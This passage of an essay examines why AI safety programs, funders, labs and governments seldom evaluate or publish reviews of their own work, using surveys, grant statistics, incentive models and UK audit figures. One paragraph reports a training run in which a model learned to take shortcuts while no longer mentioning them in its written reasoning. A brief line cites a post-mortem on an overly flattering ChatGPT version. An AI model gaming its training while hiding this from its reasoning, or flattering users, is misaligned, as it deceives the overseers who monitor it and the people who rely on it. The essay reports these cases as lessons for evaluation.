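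The policy has kept changing. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In one of the April versions, Anthropic says it remains free to pause. The May version rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that could substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic's models may already give significant help, but they don't meet the new threshold. The company says the new wording better fits the danger it is worried about, which may well be true. Evaluators will still have to apply the old wording too, to see what it would have required.

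### Other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published safety frameworks, but it is unclear whether any of them has assessed its own framework as Anthropic did. The explanations that come with new versions are the first place to look.

Google DeepMind has, however, published a frank review of one of its research programs. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A much simpler method, training a basic classifier directly on the internal activity, worked better, especially on kinds of request that were missing from the training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

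This passes the third test better than Anthropic's assessment does, because the simpler method shows what researchers could have achieved without the technique. It doesn't show what the team would have discovered by working on something else, and failure at one practical task doesn't make the technique useless for others.

OpenAI had an even more obvious program to review. In July 2023 it created a team to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. It is unclear whether the company has published an account of what the team achieved or how much computing power it received.

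Companies also publish incident reports, which are easy to mistake for policy reviews. OpenAI published a post-mortem in 2025 on an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls after incidents during outside testing. These reports explain specific failures, whereas a policy review must also cover the occasions when nothing went wrong and whether the policy was the reason.

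*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training mistake at Google. The company has a policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, because a penalty might teach the model to hide things. In one training run, staff penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less openly and more often took them without mentioning them.

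The accident let Google see, in only one run, what happens without its policy, a comparison that most policy reviews lack. To review the policy, Google would have to find out how often its staff break the rule and whether models trained under it are easier to monitor.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Outsiders have mostly scored companies on whether they keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues rated 16 companies on the commitments that the US government obtained from 2023 onwards. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based on public disclosures, so a zero may mean that a company protects its models badly or that it doesn't disclose how it protects them.

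The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies more broadly. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and three companies received failing grades. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it runs a wide range of tests and works with various outside testers. Rankings like this probably put some pressure on companies, but they can't show whether the extra tests led companies to fix anything.

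A company can comply with its safety commitments without being effective, because doing what it promised may make no difference. Anthropic gives evidence of compliance when it reports that it meets its voluntary commitments partly by offering rewards for reporting security flaws and by running an email address for safety complaints. Evidence of effectiveness would be the number of serious problems that outsiders reported through these channels, and how many of them Anthropic's own staff would have missed.

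The same distinction will matter for the audits now being arranged in the United States. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The auditors' first findings will come later. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

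If those standards require only that controls exist, an audit could easily miss a failure like Anthropic's eleven-month gap. The company had working filters on its public products and a written policy requiring them, so an auditor who checked those two things would have found no problem. To find the gap, the auditor would have had to list every way people could reach the models and test the filters on each one. To judge whether the filters were effective, the auditor would also have had to estimate how many dangerous requests they stopped, and how many of those the model would have refused or answered uselessly without them.

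## The argument that the work is too hard or too urgent to evaluate

People who run AI safety programs have a serious argument for not putting much effort into evaluating them. Ryan Kidd of MATS made most of it in 2026, in the discussion that followed Thomas-Walters's audit of 17 training programs. It has five premises:

1. Nobody can observe the goal. According to Kidd, most of the value of AI safety work comes from reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. If the disaster never comes, nobody can tell whether the work prevented it.
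2. Measures available sooner may mislead. Kidd pointed out that people in the field seriously disagree about whether one of its best-known inventions, training models on human feedback, did good or harm.
3. A few exceptional successes may carry most of the value, so averages are uninformative. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, made this case for Open Philanthropy.
4. Results arrive too late to use. Kidd said that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and expects artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within a few years.
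5. Evaluation takes scarce expert time. Kidd thinks a good evaluator would have to understand AI safety strategy as well as data analysis, and funders already struggle to hire such people.

If all five hold, an evaluator could spend a year producing a number that nobody should act on. Kidd would still fund an independent evaluator for the field if MATS didn't have an obvious conflict of interest.

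### Checking the earlier steps

A fellowship is supposed to reduce the risk of catastrophe through several earlier steps. Most of those steps are ordinary events that people can check, even though nobody will ever show that the fellowship cut the risk from, say, 29.5% to 29.4%.

This point came up in a 2023 forum discussion, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* Longtermist projects aim mainly to improve the far future, often by preventing extinction. One participant said that such work has no concrete feedback loops, meaning no results that arrive soon enough to correct it. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, replied that preventing extinction gives no feedback, but the steps toward it do. For example, researchers can test how well they identify known pathogens in genetic sequencing data. The other participant agreed that this gives some indication of progress,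 but said it was several layers removed from what Kaufman cares about, unlike a count of lives saved by mosquito nets.

Both are right, because checks on early steps are much better at exposing failures than at proving successes. If the invented fellowship described earlier adds nobody to the field, it can't have made AI safer by adding researchers, even if the rest of its theory of change looks promising. But if it adds 15 people, the later steps are still in doubt. A funder deciding what to stop paying for mostly needs to find failures, so these early checks are useful for that decision.

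A fellowship may also work by several routes. Commenters on the audit suggested that programs save employers from screening candidates, introduce people who go on to found organisations, and steer people into more useful jobs than they would otherwise have chosen. A count of extra placements would miss much of this, but evaluators can check the steps in each route. Thomas-Walters suggested measuring the screening benefit, at least crudely, by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. Writing the routes down beforehand would make it harder for a program to name a new one whenever an old one falls short.

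### Disagreement about whether work helped or harmed

Early steps are less useful if nobody knows whether they lead towards the goal or away from it. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it towards the answers they prefer. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. RLHF also made AI models more useful and profitable, which may have sped up the development of dangerous ones.

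In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF by arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems until someone has tried the basic solution, and that someone would eventually have developed RLHF anyway. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. Oliver Habryka disagreed strongly in the comments. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and thought ChatGPT alone had advanced AI as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have.

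These estimates are very far apart, but much of the disagreement is about things people can test or look up. Christiano cited side-by-side comparisons in which RLHF made a real but modest difference, and researchers could repeat them. He thought ChatGPT took off mainly because OpenAI had built it as an assistant for ordinary users and made it easy to try. Habryka said that Anthropic, which had many of the same staff, was the only other lab focused on advancing AI that had set up RLHF by then. Interviews at the other labs could establish how close they were to doing the same.

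An evaluation like this would narrow the dispute without ending it. No study of work done before 2021 can show whether RLHF's successors will control systems much smarter than people. But evaluators can estimate how much a project sped things up without settling that question, and leave readers to decide whether the speedup was worth it.

Christiano's post is one of the better self-reviews published in the field. It covers a specific project, admits that his schedule for the language-model work was about 2.5 times too optimistic, and guesses at what would have happened otherwise. He was defending himself, so an outsider's review would deserve more weight. Better records would also have helped. Habryka recalled Christiano saying before ChatGPT that RLHF was unlikely to have so large an effect, but admitted he might be misremembering.

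### When a few successes carry most of the value

In hits-based giving, a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, because a few enormous successes can make up for the failures. Karnofsky compared two imaginary $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and another with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally promising.

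Karnofsky argued against demanding strong evidence before making a grant, because that would rule out ideas that nobody else has funded. This argument is about choosing grants, and gives no reason to skip reviewing them afterwards. His own case for funding risky projects in the hope of a few large successes relies on writers having traced what past grants achieved. He cites the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill.

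Small samples do become nearly useless when successes are rare. Suppose every grant costs $100,000, a hit is worth $10 million, and all other grants are worth nothing. A good fund gets a hit from 5% of its grants, and a mediocre one from 1%.

| | Good fund | Mediocre fund |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a grant | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of no hits in 20 grants | 36% | 82% |
| Chance of no hits in 100 grants | 0.6% | 37% |
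| Expected hits in 820 grants | 41 | 8 |

Someone who reviewed 20 of the good fund's grants would have a 36% chance of finding nothing and concluding, wrongly, that it had wasted its money. With 820 grants, about as many as the Long-Term Future Fund made, luck would hardly ever make one fund look like the other. (If hits were much rarer, even that would be too few. At one hit per 1,000 grants, a fund would have a 44% chance of getting none in 820.)

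Since one hit is worth as much as 100 grants cost, a reviewer with only 20 grants should find the biggest apparent success and investigate how much of it the grant caused. Suppose the 20 grants cost $2 million and include one hit. The fund got back five times what it spent if its grant caused all of that success, but only half if the grant caused a tenth of it. The reviewer should look just as hard for grants that did great harm, since one of those could cancel out a hit. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing chair named seven outstanding grantees in 2023, and reviewing those seven would probably reveal more about the fund than reviewing seven chosen at random.

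Hits-based giving needs this kind of checking because its famous examples may be unrepresentative. Peter Hurford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* raised the possibility that people remember the hits and forget the misses. Hurford offered $1,500, later $2,000, for a study of whether foundations that take big risks do better than those that prefer proven methods. The plan was to pick 40 large grants and judge them without knowing who had made them, which he and a colleague expected to take about 70 hours. He gave up on that version in August 2017, before anyone had tested whether hits are too hard to count, because most of the largest foundations had no public digital record of their grants and most existing records began after 2000.

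The same argument applies to people. One commenter who works with ML4Good said that its bootcamps take about 15 participants but mostly exist for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison of applicants just above and just below the cutoff would never include those three. Thomas-Walters agreed that such a comparison is more useful for deciding whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether it should exist, but replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the program may make the least difference to them.

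That is plausible, but a small effect on an exceptional person can still matter a lot. If one researcher is worth 20 ordinary ones, raising that person's chance of entering the field by five percentage points is worth as much as adding one ordinary researcher. No survey could detect a five-point change in three people. A program that thinks most of its value comes from such people could at least trace each of their careers and ask their employers and co-founders what the program changed.

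### The urgency argument at MATS

One participant in the discussion of the audit, with a background in global health, proposed that MATS run a single round as an experiment. MATS would admit people by lottery from among its best applicants, then follow both the winners and the losers, perhaps for three to five years.

Kidd objected that mentors, rather than MATS staff, choose the fellows. The mentors are volunteers, and the best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants. MATS can't make them accept whoever wins a lottery, and trying to might drive them away. Kidd also said that every cohort counts when so little time may be left, and that even slightly weaker fellows could waste the top mentors' time.

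The objection about mentors is a good one. A lottery among applicants whom a mentor rated equally would mostly avoid it, but there might be too few ties to learn much from. The strength of the objection about time depends on how much time remains. If three years remain and MATS runs two cohorts a year, results that take 18 months would still come in time to improve the last three cohorts. If only one year remains, they would come too late.

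Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is a reason to study past applicants instead. Such a study wouldn't randomise anyone, give a mentor an unwanted fellow or make any cohort worse. It wouldn't delay anybody either, since people who applied in 2024 or earlier have already had their 18 months. Kidd suggested something similar, a database that tracks the careers of everyone working in AI safety. Kidd also suggested that an expert panel judge fellows' research at the end of the program, which would give an answer sooner.

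Unlike a lottery, a study of past applicants can't fully escape selection effects, and it is easier to manipulate. The participant who proposed the lottery pointed out that a program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results were favorable. Thomas-Walters recommended publicly registering the methods and the outcomes to be measured before anyone sees the data, and having the applicants' careers classified by someone who doesn't know which of them got in.

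### A finding that newer models overtook

Delay is a bigger problem when the thing under study changes quickly. The best example is a trial of AI models rather than of an institution's work, but it shows how delay can affect a careful study in this field.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little lab experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

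The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Hong and colleagues learned more by dividing the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, which suggests that the models gave some help.

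The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Developers had released newer models before the sessions ended. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* what they and their colleagues had found in the participants' saved conversations and lab notebooks. The 2025 models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

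This changes how to read the original result. On one task, Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 finished, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the earlier figures. Using the trial as evidence about today's models could be falsely reassuring, though it would take another trial to show how much more the new models help.

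Much of the study is still useful. The 6.6% is a baseline for what beginners can do without AI, and a new model doesn't change it. Experts had disagreed widely about that number. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists for predictions before they knew the results, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it, and the virologists' predictions were furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%. Because these predictions were on record, nobody could credibly claim afterwards to have expected the result. When 65 of the 77 answered again, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 and nine had raised it.

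The saved conversations made the November analysis possible, and other researchers can reuse the step-by-step measures with newer models. Similarly, the estimate of extra placements from an evaluation of a 2024 fellowship might be wrong for 2027, when employers may be hiring different people, but the next evaluator could still use the forecasts, application scores and career records.

### The cost in expert time

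The biology trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors. Hardly any AI safety program could justify spending that much on an evaluation, and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose average grant was a little over $40,000, couldn't do it for each grant.

But most of the studies the field lacks would be far smaller. BlueDot's staff looked up 342 people online, the evaluators of AI Safety Camp looked up 101, and Sempere reviewed 23 grants by himself. Looking up careers takes patience and a clear definition of a safety job, but very little knowledge of AI strategy. Kidd's point about scarce expertise is stronger for judging whether a fellow's research was any good. Even then, another participant replied, few people in AI safety have any training in measuring impact, so a good evaluation would probably need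 both kinds of expert.

One commenter thought that programs obviously work, so they should forget about evaluation and hire a talented product manager to improve them. That might be good advice for a program that does work, but a program that mostly admits people who would have entered the field anyway could follow it for years and improve the participants' experience without bringing many more people into the field.

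### Gaps that difficulty doesn't explain

These arguments largely explain why the field has so few precise estimates of impact. Success at the final goal cannot be observed directly, samples are small, big successes are rare, and experts would disagree about whether some of those successes were good. A funder's claim that its grants had cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would not be credible.

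Difficulty and urgency don't explain why only two of the 17 training programs published a response rate for their surveys. A program that reports what percentage of respondents found jobs already knows how many people responded, and it could publish that number without an expert's help or delaying a cohort.

Difficulty and urgency also don't explain why so few institutions write down what they expect. Open Philanthropy's staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast. Someone who has no idea whether AI will cause a catastrophe can still predict how many of 100 fellows will hold safety jobs in 18 months.

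Difficulty is an even worse explanation for keeping existing reviews private. For Coefficient Giving's private investigations of MATS, somebody has already found the experts and used their time. The evaluation work that the Long-Term Future Fund commissioned and disliked may be a partial exception, if the task proved too hard. A funder may also have good reasons to keep parts of a review private, such as sparing individual fellows embarrassment, but those reasons concern how publication might harm the people involved, including the funder.

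## Incentives against looking back

An institution that finishes a review but keeps it private was evidently able to do the work, so its reasons for not publishing probably have to do with what it could gain or lose by doing so. AI safety institutions are not unusual in this. The British government has far more money and many more trained evaluators than they do, but in 2025 it could show good evaluation plans for only about a third of its biggest projects.

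### How often other institutions evaluate their work

The National Audit Office's *Evaluating government spending* (2021) reports that only nine of the government's 108 most complex and important projects in 2019 had robust evaluation plans. Those nine accounted for 8% of the projects' £432 billion total cost. Another 77, accounting for 64%, had no evaluation arrangements. Departments already had official guidance to evaluate their work, and the auditors had made similar complaints in 2013.

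Departments also spent very little on evaluation. The auditors estimated that the main departments commissioned at least £84 million of outside evaluation in 2019–20, or about £1 for every £10,500 of the government's £885 billion total spending. This estimate excludes evaluation by the departments' own staff.

The government set up an Evaluation Task Force in 2021, and the task force has since reviewed the major projects again. Moore (2025) gives the figures for each round in a presentation for the task force.

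| Round | Projects with robust plans | Share of spending covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8% of 108 | 8% of £432 billion |
| 2023 | 22% of 244 | 41% of £805 billion |
| 2024 | 30% of 227 | 44% of £834 billion |
| 2025 | 34% of 227 | 45% of £834 billion |

(These are plans. Nobody knows yet how many will become finished studies.)

Moore thinks the review itself partly caused the improvement. According to the Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025), senior officials wrote in 2024 to the people in charge of projects without robust plans and asked for plans by a deadline, then set a second deadline in December. Between the last two rounds, about nine more of the same 227 projects qualified. Some of them may have sent in plans they already had. The review also didn't reassess the projects that had passed in 2023, so their status couldn't get worse. Still, the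 projects hadn't become easier to evaluate in those few months, so being asked by the Treasury seems to have made some difference.

The UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* describes evaluation as a requirement for every major project, of which there are now 213, costing £996.3 billion in total. A requirement may not be enough, since the National Audit Office found in 2021 that the Treasury had attached evaluation conditions to some funding but had no formal way to check whether departments met them.

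The World Bank comes much closer to evaluating all its work. Its staff write a completion report on nearly every project it lends to, and its Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the bank's board rather than its managers, checks the ratings in those reports. Many of these projects have goals that are hard to measure, such as better courts or more capable ministries, so an institution can review this kind of work if its rules require it.

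The World Bank's experience also shows the limits of requiring evaluation reports. *Learning from Evaluation*, by the bank's own evaluators, examines why the bank doesn't learn more from these reports. It cites weak evidence, reports that come too late, and a rating process that distracts people from learning, but its main explanation is that "learning has taken a backseat to accountability". A manager who is mainly concerned with the rating is likely to write a report that argues for a better one.

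### Four accounts of why organisations avoid results

In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) observed that politicians and officials usually present a reform as though it were certain to work. Having made that promise, they can't risk learning that it failed. Campbell called them "trapped administrators" and wrote that most of them sensibly prefer evaluations whose results they can control. Vague evidence suits them, because without a proper comparison nobody can prove that a program failed.

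One of Campbell's examples shows that honest evaluation can be unwelcome even when a policy works. After a record number of road deaths in 1955, Connecticut's governor ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor announced that the program had saved 40 lives. Campbell and a colleague looked at more years of data and found that deaths had often risen or fallen by nearly as much before the crackdown. Part of the drop was also to be expected, because an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a better one. They concluded that the crackdown had done some good, but a governor who can already claim to have saved 40 lives gains nothing from a study that supports only a weaker claim.

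Campbell also gave trapped administrators mock advice on how to get a favourable evaluation. One method is to collect grateful testimonials. He wrote that these will be warmest if people give their names, reply directly to the agency that helped them, expect to need it again, and are a small, self-selected group. Alumni surveys in AI safety meet at least some of these conditions, because only some alumni reply and a fellowship's staff and mentors can often help or hinder their careers. Another method is to compare a program's participants with people who were less promising to begin with. A fellowship could do this without meaning to deceive, by comparing its fellows with everyone it rejected.

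In a 1972 essay on what he called the self-evaluating organisation, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described evaluation and organisation as partly contradictory. An evaluator keeps asking whether a program should change or close, while an organisation needs staff committed to the program, clients who rely on it, and backers who expect it to continue. An organisation that really evaluated itself would have to be willing to abolish its own programs. Wildavsky began by thinking it was bad for organisations not to evaluate themselves, and ended up wondering why any of them do.

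He noticed that an organisation can avoid some of this conflict by putting the burden of change on others. Its leaders can evaluate the lower levels, or it can evaluate other organisations. This fits AI safety grantmaking fairly well. Funders investigate their grantees when a grant comes up for renewal, and the grantee has to change or lose the money. Reviews of whether the funder itself chose well are much rarer.

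About 30 years later, researchers tested Wildavsky's ideas on public bodies. Six factors drawn from his essay explained 46% of the variation in how much these bodies evaluated themselves. They evaluated themselves more when their leaders supported it and employees took part, and less when many of their units were evaluating at once. So the conflict he described doesn't make self-evaluation impossible, and leaders' support seems to matter.

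*It pays to be ignorant* (Pritchett, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is timid or bureaucratic. Lant Pritchett, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, modelled advocates who sincerely believe in a program and want more money for it. They need support from several groups with different standards. Core supporters will back the program on little evidence, the general public needs to think it does a fair amount of good, and a few hard-headed economists want a rigorous trial. If the program is extraordinarily effective, a trial will win over all of them. If it is merely decent, an accurate estimate may disappoint the public, and the advocate does better to run a pilot and publicise it.

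The hypothetical fellowship described earlier can advertise a cost of about $43,000 for each graduate in a safety job, but after an honest study it would have to advertise $200,000 for each placement that would not have happened without it. It might be the best fellowship in the field and still look several times worse than a rival that publishes only the first kind of figure. If every program published the second kind, none would be at a disadvantage, but the first to do so takes a risk for everyone else's benefit.

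Pritchett also described a kind of truce among advocates. An advocate with a strong program could win money by exposing a weak one, but others might then do the same to them, so everyone keeps quiet and agrees that the cause needs more funding. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anything like this happens in AI safety, but organisations there rely on the same funders and hire each other's staff, which would make a truce easy to keep.

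More recently, *Disincentive Effects of Evaluation* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2019) similarly showed in a formal model that project designers prefer less rigorous evaluations than donors would choose.

Managers also have reason to fear that a rigorous evaluation will find no effect. In 1987, after decades of evaluating American social programs, the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the expected measured effect of any large social program is zero. He added that better-designed studies are more likely to find no effect. He was generalising from experience, partly in jest, and some programs do work. It is also unclear whether a rule about programs like job training for the unemployed applies to fellowships for people who already want to work on AI safety. But a common reason for finding no effect is that participants would have done as well without help, which is also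 the main worry about the fellowships.

### When a study pays for the institution

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these pressures could lead two equally good programs to opposite decisions. Suppose a program is considering an outside study that it will have to publish. Let p be the chance of a good result, G the extra funding that a good result would bring, L the funding that a bad result would cost, and C the price of the study. If the program thinks only about its own budget, it will commission the study when

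pG − (1 − p)L > C

| | Well-funded program | Struggling program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result (p) | 70% | 70% |
| Gain from a good result (G) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Loss from a bad result (L) | $2,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected gain, pG | $70,000 | $210,000 |
| Expected loss, (1 − p)L | $600,000 | $15,000 |
| Balance before paying for the study | −$530,000 | +$195,000 |
| Chance of success needed to break even before costs | 95% | 14% |

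Both programs have the same chance of a good result. The well-funded program should refuse even a free study, because its funders already believe in it and the study could only lower their opinion. The struggling program should agree to any study that costs less than $195,000. It would still come out slightly ahead, before subtracting the study's cost, if its chance of a good result were only 20%.

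Ryan Kidd explained AI Safety Camp's outside study in much the same way. He said the camp was struggling to raise money, while better-funded organisations had little incentive to commission such a study. He called this a clear selection effect. If Kidd is right, the lack of outside studies from richer programs is weak evidence about their character, and the camp might not have commissioned one either if it had had $35 million.

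MATS alone can't establish a pattern, and it publishes a good deal despite its funding. But two other cases fit the model. Kairos raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a shallow retrospective, and it's hard to see how a more rigorous study would have raised more. ML4Good wrote its impact assessment while applying for funding and didn't need to publish it, because the funder could read it privately.

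The selection effect makes published studies hard to compare. If the programs that commission studies are mostly short of money, the public record will contain the modest results of struggling programs and nothing about well-funded ones. A careless reader could conclude that the struggling programs are worse. But programs that expect good results also have more reason to pay for a study, which would make the published results too favourable. Without knowing which effect is stronger, nobody can estimate from the published studies how well a typical program works.

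In the example so far, the program must publish whatever the study finds. If it can hide a bad result, L drops out and the condition becomes pG > C. A $50,000 study would then leave even the well-funded program $20,000 better off on average. Outsiders would see only the good results, which come from seven in every ten studies.

Hiding a result works only if outsiders don't know about the study. Once donors hear that a program has finished one, they will take its silence as a bad sign. An institution that wants to be able to withhold its results therefore has a reason to keep the study itself secret. This is another reason why a search that finds no evaluations is weak evidence that none were done.

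The calculation is also different for the funder. When a bad result costs the program $2 million, the funder can spend that money elsewhere. With a 30% chance of failure, the study is a bad bet for the program but a good one for the funder, at least if the funder has a better use for the money. But the funder approved the original grant, so a public failure reflects on its judgement as well. Its best option is to pay for a review and keep it private. Coefficient Giving seems to have done this with MATS, although it may have had other reasons.

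(The model leaves out the wish to do good, which is a large omission in a field where many people took their jobs because they fear a catastrophe. A director who cares about the mission would want to know if the program is failing. But an internal study tells the director just as much as a published one. Caring about the mission is a strong reason to evaluate and a weaker reason to publish.)

Managers may also overestimate how much a bad evaluation would hurt their programs. In Danish local government, fewer than 1% of 600 evaluations led to the closure of the evaluated activity, while 78% led to adjustments. These managers may have avoided evaluating the activities most likely to fail, so the true risk of closure could be higher. Still, if most bad results lead to repairs instead of closure, some managers are avoiding studies that would do their programs little harm.

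### What each kind of institution has to lose

A bad result can be especially damaging for AI safety grantees because the field has few large funders. A charity with 10,000 small donors can survive losing a few hundred of them, but a fellowship that gets most of its budget from one foundation may have to close if a single grants officer loses confidence in it. A funder with a few rich donors, by contrast, can satisfy them in private and has little to gain from convincing anyone else. The anonymous critic of CEA made a similar claim about that organisation in 2022, arguing that its director put accountability to the board and funders ahead of accountability to the wider community and generally thought public evaluations weren't worthwhile.

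Criticism is also personal in a field this small. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere explained why he kept most of his judgements private. He thought some grantees would find a public evaluation unfair or stressful. Researchers who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and a negative review could lead others to treat them poorly. He thought most of them had done nothing wrong and had taken risky bets that were worth taking. His assessments were also speculative, and he worried that a wrong one could do a person disproportionate harm.

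These are good reasons, and they apply most strongly to grants to individual researchers, which made up most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. Campbell advised evaluators to judge policies rather than individual administrators, because people who feel threatened will sabotage the measurements. But an evaluator can hardly judge a grant to one researcher without also judging the researcher. Sempere recognised that publishing the evaluations might help the community understand the fund better, and asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum what they thought of the trade-off. The link between grant and person also limits who can review the grants, and perceived conflicts of interest kept Sempere from judging nearly a fifth of them.

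Small communities can also distort favourable evidence. In the discussion after the review of CEA, a former manager defended its old Pareto Fellowship project by citing the high ratings that fellows gave it. The critic asked whether the fellows had been anonymous, since complaining about the program would also have meant complaining about some influential people. CEA had promised an evaluation but never published one, so outsiders can't check the ratings or how they were collected.

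Once a project is over, there may be nobody with a reason to review it, because a failed project has no next grant to win and its former staff are busy with something new. EA Ventures, a CEA project that was supposed to introduce new projects to funders, closed without a write-up. In 2017 its co-founder, Kerry Vaughan, explained in a comment that there had been fewer exciting projects and less interest from funders than expected, and that CEA had better uses for its time. A critic thought the lack of committed funding was the main cause, and complained that the explanations had shifted over the years. Vaughan disputed this, but agreed that he had probably been wrong not to close the project with a proper write-up.

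Companies have legal risks as well. In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand the other's internal documents, and a study concluding that a safeguard didn't work would be very useful to someone who was suing over the harm it was supposed to prevent. A cautious lawyer might advise against writing that study, or might run it in a way that keeps it confidential. (Ignorance isn't a complete defence, since a court may also ask why the company never checked.)

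It is also unclear what result would be good for a company. Suppose it finds that a safety rule delayed a release by a month and prevented nothing. Investors will want to drop the rule, and the public will wonder whether the company's other rules are useful. If it finds that the rule stopped a dangerous release, it has to admit how close it came to making one. Anthropic did publish its discovery that it had left its weapons filters off for its contractors, but its policy already committed it to regular risk reports, and leaving such a discovery out of a promised report is harder than never starting a report.

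Government institutes depend on ministers for money, and Britain's AISI also depends on companies for access. If a study found that AISI's tests had changed nothing, critics could use it to argue for closing the institute. A finding that companies had ignored its warnings would embarrass the partners whose cooperation it needs. Favorable findings would be awkward too, since the clearest success would be catching a dangerous flaw that a named company had missed. AISI has little to gain from proving its worth now, because its budget is already set for several years.

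Institute staff may not have the final say on publication. The National Audit Office heard that British departments could struggle to get senior officials' approval to publish evaluations. Six of the 16 chief analysts it surveyed, who oversee research in their departments, could publish findings promptly in only some or a limited number of cases. The office also noted that the government had promised to review the new Evaluation Task Force after two or three years but had not said how it would judge its success.

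Everyday priorities can discourage evaluation even when nobody fears the results. Levine observed in the *Boston Review* that foreign aid agencies reward people for getting programs running and have long measured themselves by the number of projects and the money spent. Staff repeatedly take money from evaluation budgets to pay for the projects themselves. Similarly, the Long-Term Future Fund dropped its payout reports to save time.

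### Too few evaluators, or honest doubt

Institutions may also fail to evaluate their past work because they lack the skills, even if they don't fear bad news. Some evidence for this in AI safety comes from the head of an AI policy advocacy group, who searched the public profiles of grantmaking staff at five major funders. The search found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that most of these funders come from. The group's head also never learned what results funders would expect from such a group for $2 million. This person was competing for the funders' money, and public profiles can be incomplete. But a funder that doesn't know how to set measurable expectations will struggle to check later whether they were met.

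A participant in the discussion about CEA, whose organisation works on evaluation, thought funders were fairly positive about public reviews and that the biggest difficulty was finding people to write them. In this participant's view, anyone good enough to evaluate grants is also good enough to make them and usually takes that job instead, and writing public reviews is not much fun. This is believable, but the shortage partly reflects incentives. A funder that gives a capable hire new grants to make and no old ones to review has decided that making grants matters more. That may be the right decision when good applications are waiting, but a funder could decide otherwise.

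The same participant guessed that CEA would welcome public evaluations if they were free or very cheap. Another replied that wanting something only when it's free is almost the opposite of valuing it highly. How much an institution will pay for evaluations is a fairly good test of how much it values them. An institution that lacks only the skills to evaluate its work should be advertising for evaluators or paying outside firms, as it would if it lacked accountants.

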